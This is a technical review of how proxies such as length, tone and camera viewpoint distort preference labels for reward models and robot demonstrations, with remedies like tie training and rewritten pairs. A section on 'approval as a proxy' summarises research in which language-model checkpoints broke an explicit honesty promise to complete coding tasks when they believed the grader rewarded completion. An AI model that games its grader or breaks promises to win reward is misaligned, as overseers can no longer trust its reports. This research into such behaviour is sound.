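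The team has set aside 32 pairs for training annotators. It could give this feedback to a random 12 of its 24 annotators and show the other 12 the same pairs without it. If a third of the later pairs differ only in length, each group will make 192 judgements that measure the bias directly. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 14 percentage points in how often annotators choose the longer answer. If annotators differ a lot from one another, the change would have to be somewhat larger to be detected as reliably.

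### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not reflect a stable preference, although training assumes that they do. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

In PRISM, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When one person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are. The paired PluriHarms prompts were not identical, and some deserved different scores.

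Inconsistency alone would act as noise, shrinking the weights of both accuracy and length. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms the less consistent annotators also leaned in one direction, with the less consistent half rating prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average. They also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

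In the simulation behind that figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed it for 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from using a different group of people, regardless of their consistency.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so someone who carefully separates mild from severe privacy violations could score as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

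Showing annotators the same pair twice tests their consistency more directly. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and say that judging one person's reliability takes 15 to 20 repeats. The team plans 48 pairs per person, so 5 to 8% is only about three repeats each. With 72 repeats across all 24 annotators, the team could estimate overall consistency to within about 10 percentage points, but it would have too few per person to decide whom to exclude.

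### Whose values the corrections serve

Each of these remedies gives the designers more influence over what counts as a good answer. A team that trains annotators to ignore length may be correcting a mistake, or it may be imposing its own taste for short answers on people who find longer explanations useful. Similarly, if consistent annotators are also stricter, filtering out the others changes whose standards the model learns.

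The case for correcting annotators' judgments is strong when they fail by a standard they accept. Someone whose task is to find factual errors presumably doesn't want an assertive tone to hide them. The team can test this by showing annotators the evidence from the expert check and asking them to choose again. A random half should choose again without the evidence, because some people would change their minds anyway. If many more people switch with the evidence than without it, the original choices were mistakes about the facts. If people still prefer the confident answer after learning that it is wrong, that is a preference, and the team needs a reason to overrule it.

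Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions don't change people's underlying values, which is plausible in a task where everyone learned the same scoring system. In ordinary feedback, people use their own values, so it is harder to tell whether an instruction has changed how they judge or what they want. The researchers also suggest steering people towards a rule because it helps the algorithm learn more efficiently, an aim the annotators may not share.

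Uncorrected labels aren't neutral either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people who know their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want. The wording of the task and the choice of pairs also influence the labels. A reasonable policy is to correct factual mistakes freely, decide before collection which tastes to overrule and why, and keep the original labels so that others can make a different choice.

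### Approval as a proxy

No balanced design can remove the proxy "what the annotator will approve of". The label records which answer the annotator approved of, so this proxy predicts the label perfectly, and the team can't find pairs in which approval and the label favor different answers. The team can separate approval from truth only in cases where it knows that the annotator was wrong and corrects the label.

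In the balanced sample with annotators who favour length, there are 200 such cases among 1,000 pairs. If an expert corrects them all, accuracy predicts all 1,000 labels, while the annotators' approval predicts only 800. But the labels now also match the expert's approval, so a model could learn to predict that instead, and it would then reproduce any of the expert's mistakes that nobody has caught.

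Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study this problem in language models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where a grader is whatever process scores the output. They argue that the usual remedy for a proxy, adding training cases in which it conflicts with the true goal, may fail here because a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in those cases too.

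Reward-seeking does not always look like cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could rig a coding test but does the task properly because it decides that a grader would probably notice. Its behaviour is exactly what the developers wanted, and annotators would give it the same label as honest work.

Since normal behaviour can't distinguish the two motives, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader valued completing the task over honesty, while the developer's leadership valued honesty more. The other set swapped these preferences. The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

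In the test, the model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model also tended to become more sensitive to the grader during training on coding tasks where the only issue was style, such as which of two kinds of quotation marks to use.

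This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected these checkpoints, but the effect may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The documents also described an automated grader, so applying the result to human annotators is an inference.

More varied training might make the problem worse. A rule such as "write long answers" earns reward only where long answers win, while predicting what the grader will approve of earns reward everywhere. Each time the team balances away a proxy such as length, it therefore removes a competitor to approval-seeking. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even when it is very rare at the start.

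Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could test whether variety has this effect. The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is about the variety of reinforcement learning as a whole. Balancing length and tone within response pairs is a much smaller change, and it removes proxies that models are known to learn.

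## Adding rewritten pairs to data already collected

Many teams inherit their data and can't go back to the annotators. Suppose the team has only its first 1,000 pairs, in which the accurate answer is longer in 900 and shorter in 100, and its reward model can identify the accurate answer in 75% of pairs. Training on these labels gives a weight of 0.5 to the model's estimate of accuracy and 1.4 to length. A language model can create more pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter by shortening accurate answers and lengthening inaccurate ones. This is called counterfactual data augmentation. The designer, rather than an annotator, labels the new pairs, marking the accurate answer as preferred.

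Such a label is an assumption about what people want, not an observation of what they chose. If the annotators ignore length, the assumption is fairly safe, since they would usually have chosen the same answer. If they like long answers, the label replaces their preference with the team's assumption. Adding 800 rewritten pairs would balance the lengths and, by the earlier variance formula, reduce the standard error of the length weight from 0.105 to 0.047. But the team would learn nothing new about its annotators. It should mark assigned labels in the dataset so that later users can tell them from human judgements.

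Assigned labels can also overcorrect for length. In this example, about 600 rewritten pairs bring the weight for length to zero, and 800 push it to −0.2, so the model penalises long answers. The assigned labels contain no mistakes, while annotators chose the wrong answer in a tenth of the original pairs, so short accurate answers win more reliably than long ones. If the rewritten pairs keep the annotators' original labels, including the mistakes, 800 pairs bring the weight to zero.

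### Making a rejected answer more biased

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a cautious version of this technique on four open reward models. For one bias at a time, they searched the models' training data for pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add it, for example by filling the answer with jargon. The preferred answer and the label stayed the same. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per bias, and for lists and jargon they mixed in 250 ordinary examples.

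The assumption here is modest. The answer had already lost, and the researchers assume only that jargon would not have made it win.

They tested the models on the human-judged rewritten pairs described earlier. Averaged over the five biases, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs before the extra training and 32.5% after it. The average gap between how often models and people chose the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed.

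| Bias | Change in models' preference for the biased version (95% interval) | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists and structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

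The models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version less often, as people do, but still disagreed with people about which pairs were the exceptions. Some of that disagreement may be unavoidable, because the published agreement rates imply that all three human judges agreed on only about one in six length pairs, compared with more than half of the vagueness pairs.

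The results for flattery and lists suggest overcorrection, although both increases are within the margin of error. People had chosen the structured version about as often as the models had, so there was little to correct, and training against structure moved the models away from people's preferences. The models had already chosen the flattering version less often than people did. The team can avoid overcorrecting by testing its annotators on a bias first and not training against it if people and the model already agree.

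In every new pair, only the rejected answer is a GPT-4o rewrite, so traces of editing may again have become a proxy. Relying on these traces would not have helped on the test, because both answers there were rewrites. The stable RewardBench scores are evidence against a large effect, but Bharadwaj and colleagues call that benchmark a coarse measure.

Training against several biases together also worked. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for longer versions fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%. However, developers can only create such pairs for biases that someone has already identified.

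### Pairs that should tie

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to deal with proxies without listing them. In their method, Crome, a language model identifies which qualities matter in an answer, such as factuality or relevance, and then rewrites the answer to be better or worse on one of them. Each rewrite is paired with the original to form a *causal pair*, in which the better version is labelled as preferred.

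An answer with more facts is often longer too, so causal pairs can bring back the very proxy the team wants to remove. Crome therefore adds *neutral pairs*. It places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For instance, the two answers about South Africa's president might appear under a question about boiling an egg. Neither is any use there, so accuracy no longer separates them, but they still differ in length and tone. Crome does this with the original pairs and with the causal pairs. The penalty for a tie is

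−½[ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

where σ is the sigmoid function and d is the difference between the two scores. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

Training on irrelevant questions can change how a reward model scores relevant answers, because its scores often depend little on the question. When Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in a test set with unrelated ones, their reward models still picked the same answer in more than 85% of pairs (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*).

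Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to do the rewriting. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Gemma-2-9B. The pairwise models take both answers as input together.

| Type of reward model | Ordinary training (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
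|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On ordinary chat, the Bradley-Terry version of Crome was 0.9 to 2.2 points less accurate than RRM with all three language models tested. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better in 45% of cases, RRM's better in 22%, and the rest ties.

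Crome's pairwise model also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 changes that should not affect the ranking of answers, such as paraphrasing or added punctuation. But its accuracy was about 20% lower on the altered answers than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. So Crome only partly reduced the reliance on unlisted proxies.

Some of the improvement may come from the rewriter's knowledge of good answers. The pairwise model's score fell from 87.8% to 85.2% when the weaker Gemma-3-27B was the rewriter. But the neutral pairs also helped, since models trained with causal pairs alone were less robust than those trained with any kind of neutral pair. One alternative was to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions a tie, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

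Moya and colleagues studied ties in isolation. Their *tie training* adds pairs of equally good answers and chooses the winner at random. A model that relies on length will favour the longer answer in such a pair, and training penalises the model more when the shorter answer wins than it rewards the model when the longer one wins. On average this shrinks the weight for length. These pairs don't shrink the weight for accuracy, because the two answers are equally accurate.

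In the running example, suppose the model's estimate of accuracy is the same for both answers in each tie. Adding 500 ties that differ in length lowers the weight for length from 1.4 to 0.8, and adding 1,000 lowers it to 0.6. The weight for the model's estimate of accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Ties lower the weight for length more slowly than the 600 pairs with a chosen winner, but they cannot make that weight negative.

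After ordinary training, the model in the hotel experiment described at the start was 64% accurate when the misleading correlation was reversed. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports the effect of adding ties equal to 30% of the data. Ties whose two sides differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised accuracy to 87%, without lowering it while the correlation held. The same number of ties whose sides differed little raised it to only 77%, so extra data alone cannot explain the difference.

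Ties can also teach a system to ignore proxies that nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers happen to differ in them. A pair designed to show that length does not matter, by contrast, teaches the system to ignore only length.

However, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, and that some ties can increase reliance on a proxy. They scored a pool of ties with a model trained on the original data and kept those whose two answers differed most in score. In a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under a reversed correlation, while 500 random ties gave 74.6%. In a task where the number of emojis was the proxy, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

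The researchers could construct these ties because they controlled the irrelevant features. Making reliable ties from ordinary text is still an open problem. For example, if shortening an answer removes a fact the user needed, labelling the two versions as a tie teaches the model that the fact has no value.

### Reversing a label

A bolder approach is to change which answer is labelled as preferred. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of the answers with the same meaning but a different length, and others with the same length but worse content. The researchers then ignored the original labels and used a reward model to choose the preferred answers. They classified a pair as length-biased if changing only the lengths reversed the model's choice in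 more than half of the comparisons, which happened for 47% of pairs.

Each length-biased pair led to two kinds of training examples. Suppose the reward model had preferred a long answer, A, to a shorter one, B. In the first kind, B is the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is a version of A rewritten to B's length. In the second, the preferred answer is an original, and the rejected answer is a damaged version of the same length. The final training set had about 412,000 examples.

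The second kind of label is fairly safe if the damage is real. The first kind can be badly wrong because it relies on the reward model to judge content correctly once the lengths are equal. In the running example, annotators chose the longer answer in 820 pairs, and it was the accurate one in 810 of them. With equal lengths, a model that identifies the accurate answer 75% of the time would switch the label to the inaccurate answer in about 200 of those 810 pairs, and to the accurate answer in about 8 of the other 10. About 96% of the reversed labels would therefore favour the inaccurate answer.

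Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning largely stopped the reward model from favouring longer answers, but didn't clearly teach it a better way to judge them. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but guessing would score 50%. On RewardBench, average accuracy went from 48.6% to 50.6%. Accuracy on chat questions fell from 72% to 49%, and all four categories ended between 49% and 53%.

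The policy trained with this reward model nevertheless improved. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automatic judge, its length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers were a little over half as long. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, because a policy trained with ODIN, an older correction for length, wrote answers of similar length but had a win rate of only 12.2%. The gain is hard to reconcile with the reward model's near-chance performance on RewardBench, and a test with human judges would help settle which result to trust.

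Movva and colleagues reversed labels without rewriting any answers. Using their WIMHF method, they had found that Arena voters often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. They ranked the pairs by how strongly they showed this pattern, swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Performance on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

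That is a large effect from relatively few labels, and this method can't introduce traces of rewriting. But the new labels contradict the voters, who had seen both answers and preferred the unsafe one. Reversing the labels is justified only if the developer does not want a model to satisfy such requests, whatever voters prefer. A team that does this should check that its model has not started to favour refusing harmless requests.

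### Changing the training method

Other corrections for length change how the reward model learns. ODIN, from 2024, gives the model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and discourages any correlation between the quality output and length. Cai and colleagues object that two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Length can also be part of quality, for example when a user asks for an answer of at most 150 words.

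Cai and colleagues instead teach the model to recognise length by comparing two prompts for the same answer. If the preferred answer to a question has 200 words, the model learns to score it higher under the original question than under the same question with a limit of 100 words. For a rejected answer, they add a limit that the answer meets, and the model learns to score it higher with the limit than without. This method, the *response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model*, uses the usual formula to compare prompts rather than answers. A program can check whether an answer meets a limit, so these labels depend much less on assumptions about taste.

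The researchers tested the method on rewritten pairs in which the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 55.6% with ordinary training, 60.9% with ODIN and 72.4% with the new method. The method needed both kinds of training example. When the researchers trained only on preferred answers that broke a length limit, accuracy fell to 52.1%. The model had learned to use the presence of a limit as a proxy, and it marked answers down whenever the prompt contained one, even if they met it.

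Rewrites can also identify suspect pairs without adding any labels. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) alters the preferred answer's formatting, wording or tone during training, measures how much the score difference between the two answers changes, and gives less weight to pairs with large changes. On the RM-Bench questions where style favours the worse answer, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. Weights computed before training instead lowered the small model's accuracy to 38.5%. Reweighting also cannot add pairs that the data lacks.

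*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* changes the training objective to address several shortcuts together, including verbosity and an agreeable tone. Such methods don't require new pairs, but designers must still decide which features should not affect the reward.

### Rewritten pairs or new human labels

No published experiment appears to compare rewritten pairs that have assigned labels with newly collected human labels at the same cost. The studies above mostly compare one automatic method with another, or with no correction.

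The closest evidence comes from ordinary pairs rather than rewritten ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced the human labels on 155,577 pairs from Arena with labels from an AI judge. The judge's labels matched the human ones on 68% of the pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably human error, but an AI judge's label is not a reliable record of what a person would have chosen. Agreement could be higher for rewritten pairs with an obvious factual error, and lower for those that differ only in tone.

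The team could run the missing comparison itself. It would generate 600 rewritten pairs and train one reward model with the designer's labels and another with human labels for the same pairs. It would train a third on new human-labelled pairs of natural answers in which the accurate answer is shorter, collected for the same total cost. It would then evaluate all three on the same human-judged test, which should include proxies that the rewriting did not target.

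Even without the full experiment, the team can check the labels by asking annotators to judge 100 randomly chosen rewritten pairs before training on the rest. If the annotators agree with the assigned label in 90 of them, the true agreement rate for all the rewritten pairs is probably between 83% and 94%. If they agree in only 60, the team needs to find out whether the annotators missed an error, the rewrite changed something besides the intended feature, or people want something different from what the team assumed.

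## Collecting demonstrations

A demonstration has no rejected alternative, so a team can separate the intended feature from a proxy only by varying them independently across the dataset. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a person teaching a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by the bowl's position. It will still grasp the cup in every training scene, so the mistake will show only when someone moves the bowl.

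The clearest experiments on this problem involve robots and driving, where a researcher can move a camera without changing the task.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets images of only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When it drives by itself, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only if it brakes, so it never starts braking. The second network has to predict braking from pedestrians and other traffic, and it drives well.

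The driver's own action turns on the light, so every ordinary recording contains this proxy and more recordings don't help much. A team would have to hide the light or record some drives in which it is broken.

The researchers produced the same effect in Atari games and simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without the extra input, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen demonstrations better than the ordinary networks but scored lower in play. De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's results from a realistic driving simulation. A network given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions. Testing on demonstrations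 from the same source would therefore have favoured the worse driver.

Their remedy is to experiment to find which inputs are the true causes. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The method trains one policy that can work with any of these sets, then finds the right set by running the policy and recording its reward, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the sets lead to different actions. Among later methods, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to find the relevant inputs, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find and mask misleading ones.

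### Tasks tied to a viewpoint

Modern robot policies are often trained on combined data from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, which holds more than a million recorded episodes. Its component datasets have little in common, and only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one of them. When the researchers instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, all three moved to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

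To explain such failures, they consider a dataset split into two equal halves. Let u be a feature the robot should respond to, such as the instruction, and v an irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each half, u and v are independent, but the halves share no values of either feature. They measure a feature's variety by its *entropy*, H, in bits. A feature with n equally common values has an entropy of log₂ n.

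Across the whole dataset, the entropy of u is the average of its entropies in the two parts, plus one bit for which part an episode comes from:

H(u) = [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2 + 1.

The same holds for v. The *mutual information*, I(u, v), is the number of bits that one feature provides about the other. Here it is exactly 1, because the viewpoint identifies the part and provides nothing further about the instruction. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies to get a measure of shared information:

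shared information = 2·I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the parts. With one instruction and one viewpoint in each part, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With two equally common values of each feature in each part, C is 4 and it falls to 0.5. With eight values, C is 12 and it falls to 0.25.

The mutual information remains at one bit in all three cases because a model can identify the part from the viewpoint, however many viewpoints each part has. Adding viewpoints only makes that bit a smaller share of everything the model could learn. Removing it requires the parts to share viewpoints.

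Overlap may not be enough if the datasets differ in their proportions of cameras and tasks. Suppose two laboratories both use cameras A and B for tasks 1 and 2. The first uses camera A in 90% of its recordings and performs task 1 in 90%, independently, while for the second both figures are 10%. In the combined data, the camera correctly predicts the task in 82% of recordings, and the shared information is 0.32. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on this shared information for overlapping datasets, but the bound is zero here, so it can't be right in general. The camera would carry no information about the task if both laboratories used camera A in the same share of their recordings, even if their mix of tasks still differed.

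### The simulated experiments

Xing and colleagues tested the idea with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In each of ten tasks, the arm had to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started, and the instruction named that place. The researchers built training sets from two parts, each pairing a range of viewpoints with a set of bowl positions. They tested the trained policies with the pairings swapped. A person watched each attempt and scored it 1 if the robot followed the behaviour paired with that viewpoint in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction and 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear.

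They varied four things: how wide each range of viewpoints was, how far apart the two ranges were, how many bowl positions each part had (from one to five), and whether the two sets of positions were separate or interleaved. More variety within the parts and smaller gaps between them generally lowered the shortcut score and raised success on the swapped pairings. The score fell before success rose, so a policy with a low shortcut score may have stopped following the viewpoint without having learned to do the right task.

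Adding bowl positions did not help a policy that received no written instruction. The researchers suggest that, with only the image to go by, the policy could not work out which parts mattered. The experiments used 200 demonstrations per task and three kinds of policy, including π0, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. The researchers chose viewpoint ranges where behaviour was about to change, so the results show the direction of each effect but not its usual size.

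### A third object as a bridge

In the real-robot test, π0 trained on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. The researchers then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials of each new combination.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on new combinations |
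|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object came with a new task, putting paper in a basket. None of the added demonstrations showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left, so the robot still had to handle combinations it had never seen. If the four combinations in the extended data are equally common, the mutual information between object and viewpoint falls from 1 bit to 0.5, and the normalised measure from 1 to 0.4. Showing a third object from both viewpoints was enough to change the robot's behaviour, even though object and viewpoint were still correlated.

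An image generator made the synthetic images by redrawing each scene as the other camera would have seen it. This fills in the missing combinations without new recordings, much as rewriting does for text. With 20 trials per success rate, the gain from the third object is too large to be chance, but its lead over the synthetic images (15 successes against 11) could be chance. The bridge also enlarged the training set, and the researchers did not test an equal number of extra demonstrations from the original combinations. Those probably would not have produced a similar gain, because they would have repeated the same link between object and viewpoint.

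### Why more viewpoints made things worse

In another simulated experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. With two viewpoints, each covering five tasks, the shared information between viewpoint and task is 0.46, because knowing the viewpoint narrows the task down to one of five. With ten, it is 1, because each viewpoint identifies a single task. The extra viewpoints made viewpoint a better proxy for the task, so independence between the two matters more than the number of viewpoints.

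This can happen unintentionally. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, recorded at Berkeley, people moved about in the background while the collectors went from one task to the next, so the background changed along with the task. In another part, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, which Xing and colleagues consider harmless.

A link between two features is also less dangerous when neither indicates which task to do. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes policies that learned a single task from 32 environments, with 50 demonstrations in each. Each environment had its own object, so environment and object were perfectly correlated, yet the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. Because there was only one task, the policies could not use the environment to infer which task to do.

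Whether a policy follows the viewpoint also depends on the model. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the viewpoint test with more policies. With the two viewpoints furthest apart, π0 never succeeded on swapped combinations and followed the viewpoint in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, never followed the viewpoint, but it succeeded on only 10% of swapped combinations, compared with 62% of familiar ones. Changing only SmolVLA's underlying vision and language model made it start following the viewpoint.

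Gerigk and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training, in which the visual part of the policy learns to make the task hard to guess from the image. This raised π0's success on swapped combinations from 0% to 48% without reducing its success on familiar ones. In the HH-RLHF experiment described earlier, a similar method had no effect when the link was perfect. One possible reason is that Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the adversarial signal partly by its results on swapped combinations. A team would have to set up such combinations before it could do the same. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a comparable gain from another training method, which raised success from 0 to 0.58.

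### Plans that skip most combinations

Recording every combination soon becomes impractical, because N features with k values each have kᴺ combinations, or 1,024 for five features with four values each. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares plans that show every value at least once and leave the policy to combine them. The number of changes collectors must make then grows only in proportion to kN. The table applies the main plans to two features with four values each and gives the shared information, assuming equal numbers of demonstrations per combination.

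| Plan | How the collector proceeds | Combinations recorded | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | records everything | 16 | 0 |
| L | changes one feature, then returns to the starting setup | 7 | 0.31 |
| Stair | changes one feature at a time and keeps each change | 7 | 0.56 |
| Diagonal | changes every feature at once | 4 | 1 |

In simulation with two features, the L, Stair and Diagonal plans all generally did better than random combinations and came close to the Complete plan, with 20 changes of setup instead of 100. The Diagonal plan links the two features perfectly, but even this did little harm, probably because each policy had only one task to learn. With five features, only the Stair plan was clearly better than random.

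Gao and colleagues then had a real robot put a fork in a container in an office kitchen, varying the fork, its position, the container, and the table's height and surface. Under the L plan, the collectors recorded ten demonstrations of each of 16 combinations. The resulting policy succeeded in 59 of 90 tests on new pairs of values, compared with 22 for a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without variation. Training for both policies also used BridgeData V2, a large existing robot dataset. Without it, the L policy succeeded in 28 tests.

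The policy handled some new combinations of features better than others. It succeeded in 8 of 9 tests that combined a new fork with a new table height, but in only 2 of 9 that combined a new fork position with a new height. Position and height both affect how the arm has to move, so a new combination requires a new movement. A team on a limited budget could collect demonstrations of every combination of features that affect movement, and of fewer combinations of features that only change how the scene looks.

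In two other kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 tests, the L policy in 24 and the policy without variation in 1. Stair did better than L even though its features share more information by the measure in the table. Stair also includes combinations further from the starting setup, so shared information alone isn't enough to rank plans.

Two smaller tests showed limits. Without BridgeData V2, the L and Stair policies each succeeded in only 9 of 15 trials with unfamiliar objects nearby, while a policy trained without variation succeeded in all 15. Gao and colleagues suggest that varying the listed features may have created new links with unlisted ones. The benefit of variation also didn't carry over to a second task, taking the fork out of the container, which the robot had seen only in the starting setup.

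Later work tries to focus data collection where a policy is weakest. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested which of two features a policy uses when the two always occur together in training. For instance, after training in which every star was blue and every cup red, they asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were present. One policy, π0.5, followed the colour word in about 79% of the cases where it clearly followed either word. Across six policies, colour was generally the strongest cue and size the weakest.

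Qi and colleagues' plan extends Stair with extra combinations in which the weaker feature stays fixed while the stronger one takes every value. In four comparisons on a real robot, each with 48 trials per plan, the robot succeeded 62% of the time with their plan, 46% with random combinations and 33% with L. On one task with only 100 demonstrations, their plan also did better than recording all 16 combinations, which left about six demonstrations for each. But they did not compare their plan with Stair, so the gain may not come from the extra combinations.

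Other teams choose the next demonstrations from test results. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, retrain a policy with different amounts of data for each feature, estimate how much more data would help, and then collect demonstrations for the most promising features. In simulation, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when they were spread equally. Estimating the curves took about 4,000 simulated trials per policy, far more than most teams could run on a real robot. However, they report that a less demanding estimate, based on the policy's internal representations, worked almost as well. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, start with the diagonal and extend it feature by feature over several rounds. They report large savings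 compared with collecting data without such a strategy.

### Written demonstrations

Written demonstrations can have the same problem. If clinicians write all the medical answers and programmers write all the coding ones, the answers on each subject will reflect their writers' usual length and tone. If the clinicians usually write long answers, a language model trained on them may respond at length to any medical question, even "What is a normal body temperature?"

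Differences between writers can also link accuracy to length. Suppose careful writers average 300 words and are accurate 95% of the time, while hurried writers average 100 words and are accurate 75% of the time. A model that learns to imitate both groups may be accurate only about 75% of the time when a user asks for a short answer, even if it could have done better. The team should ask the careful writers for both short and long answers, because removing the hurried writers' answers would leave no short demonstrations.

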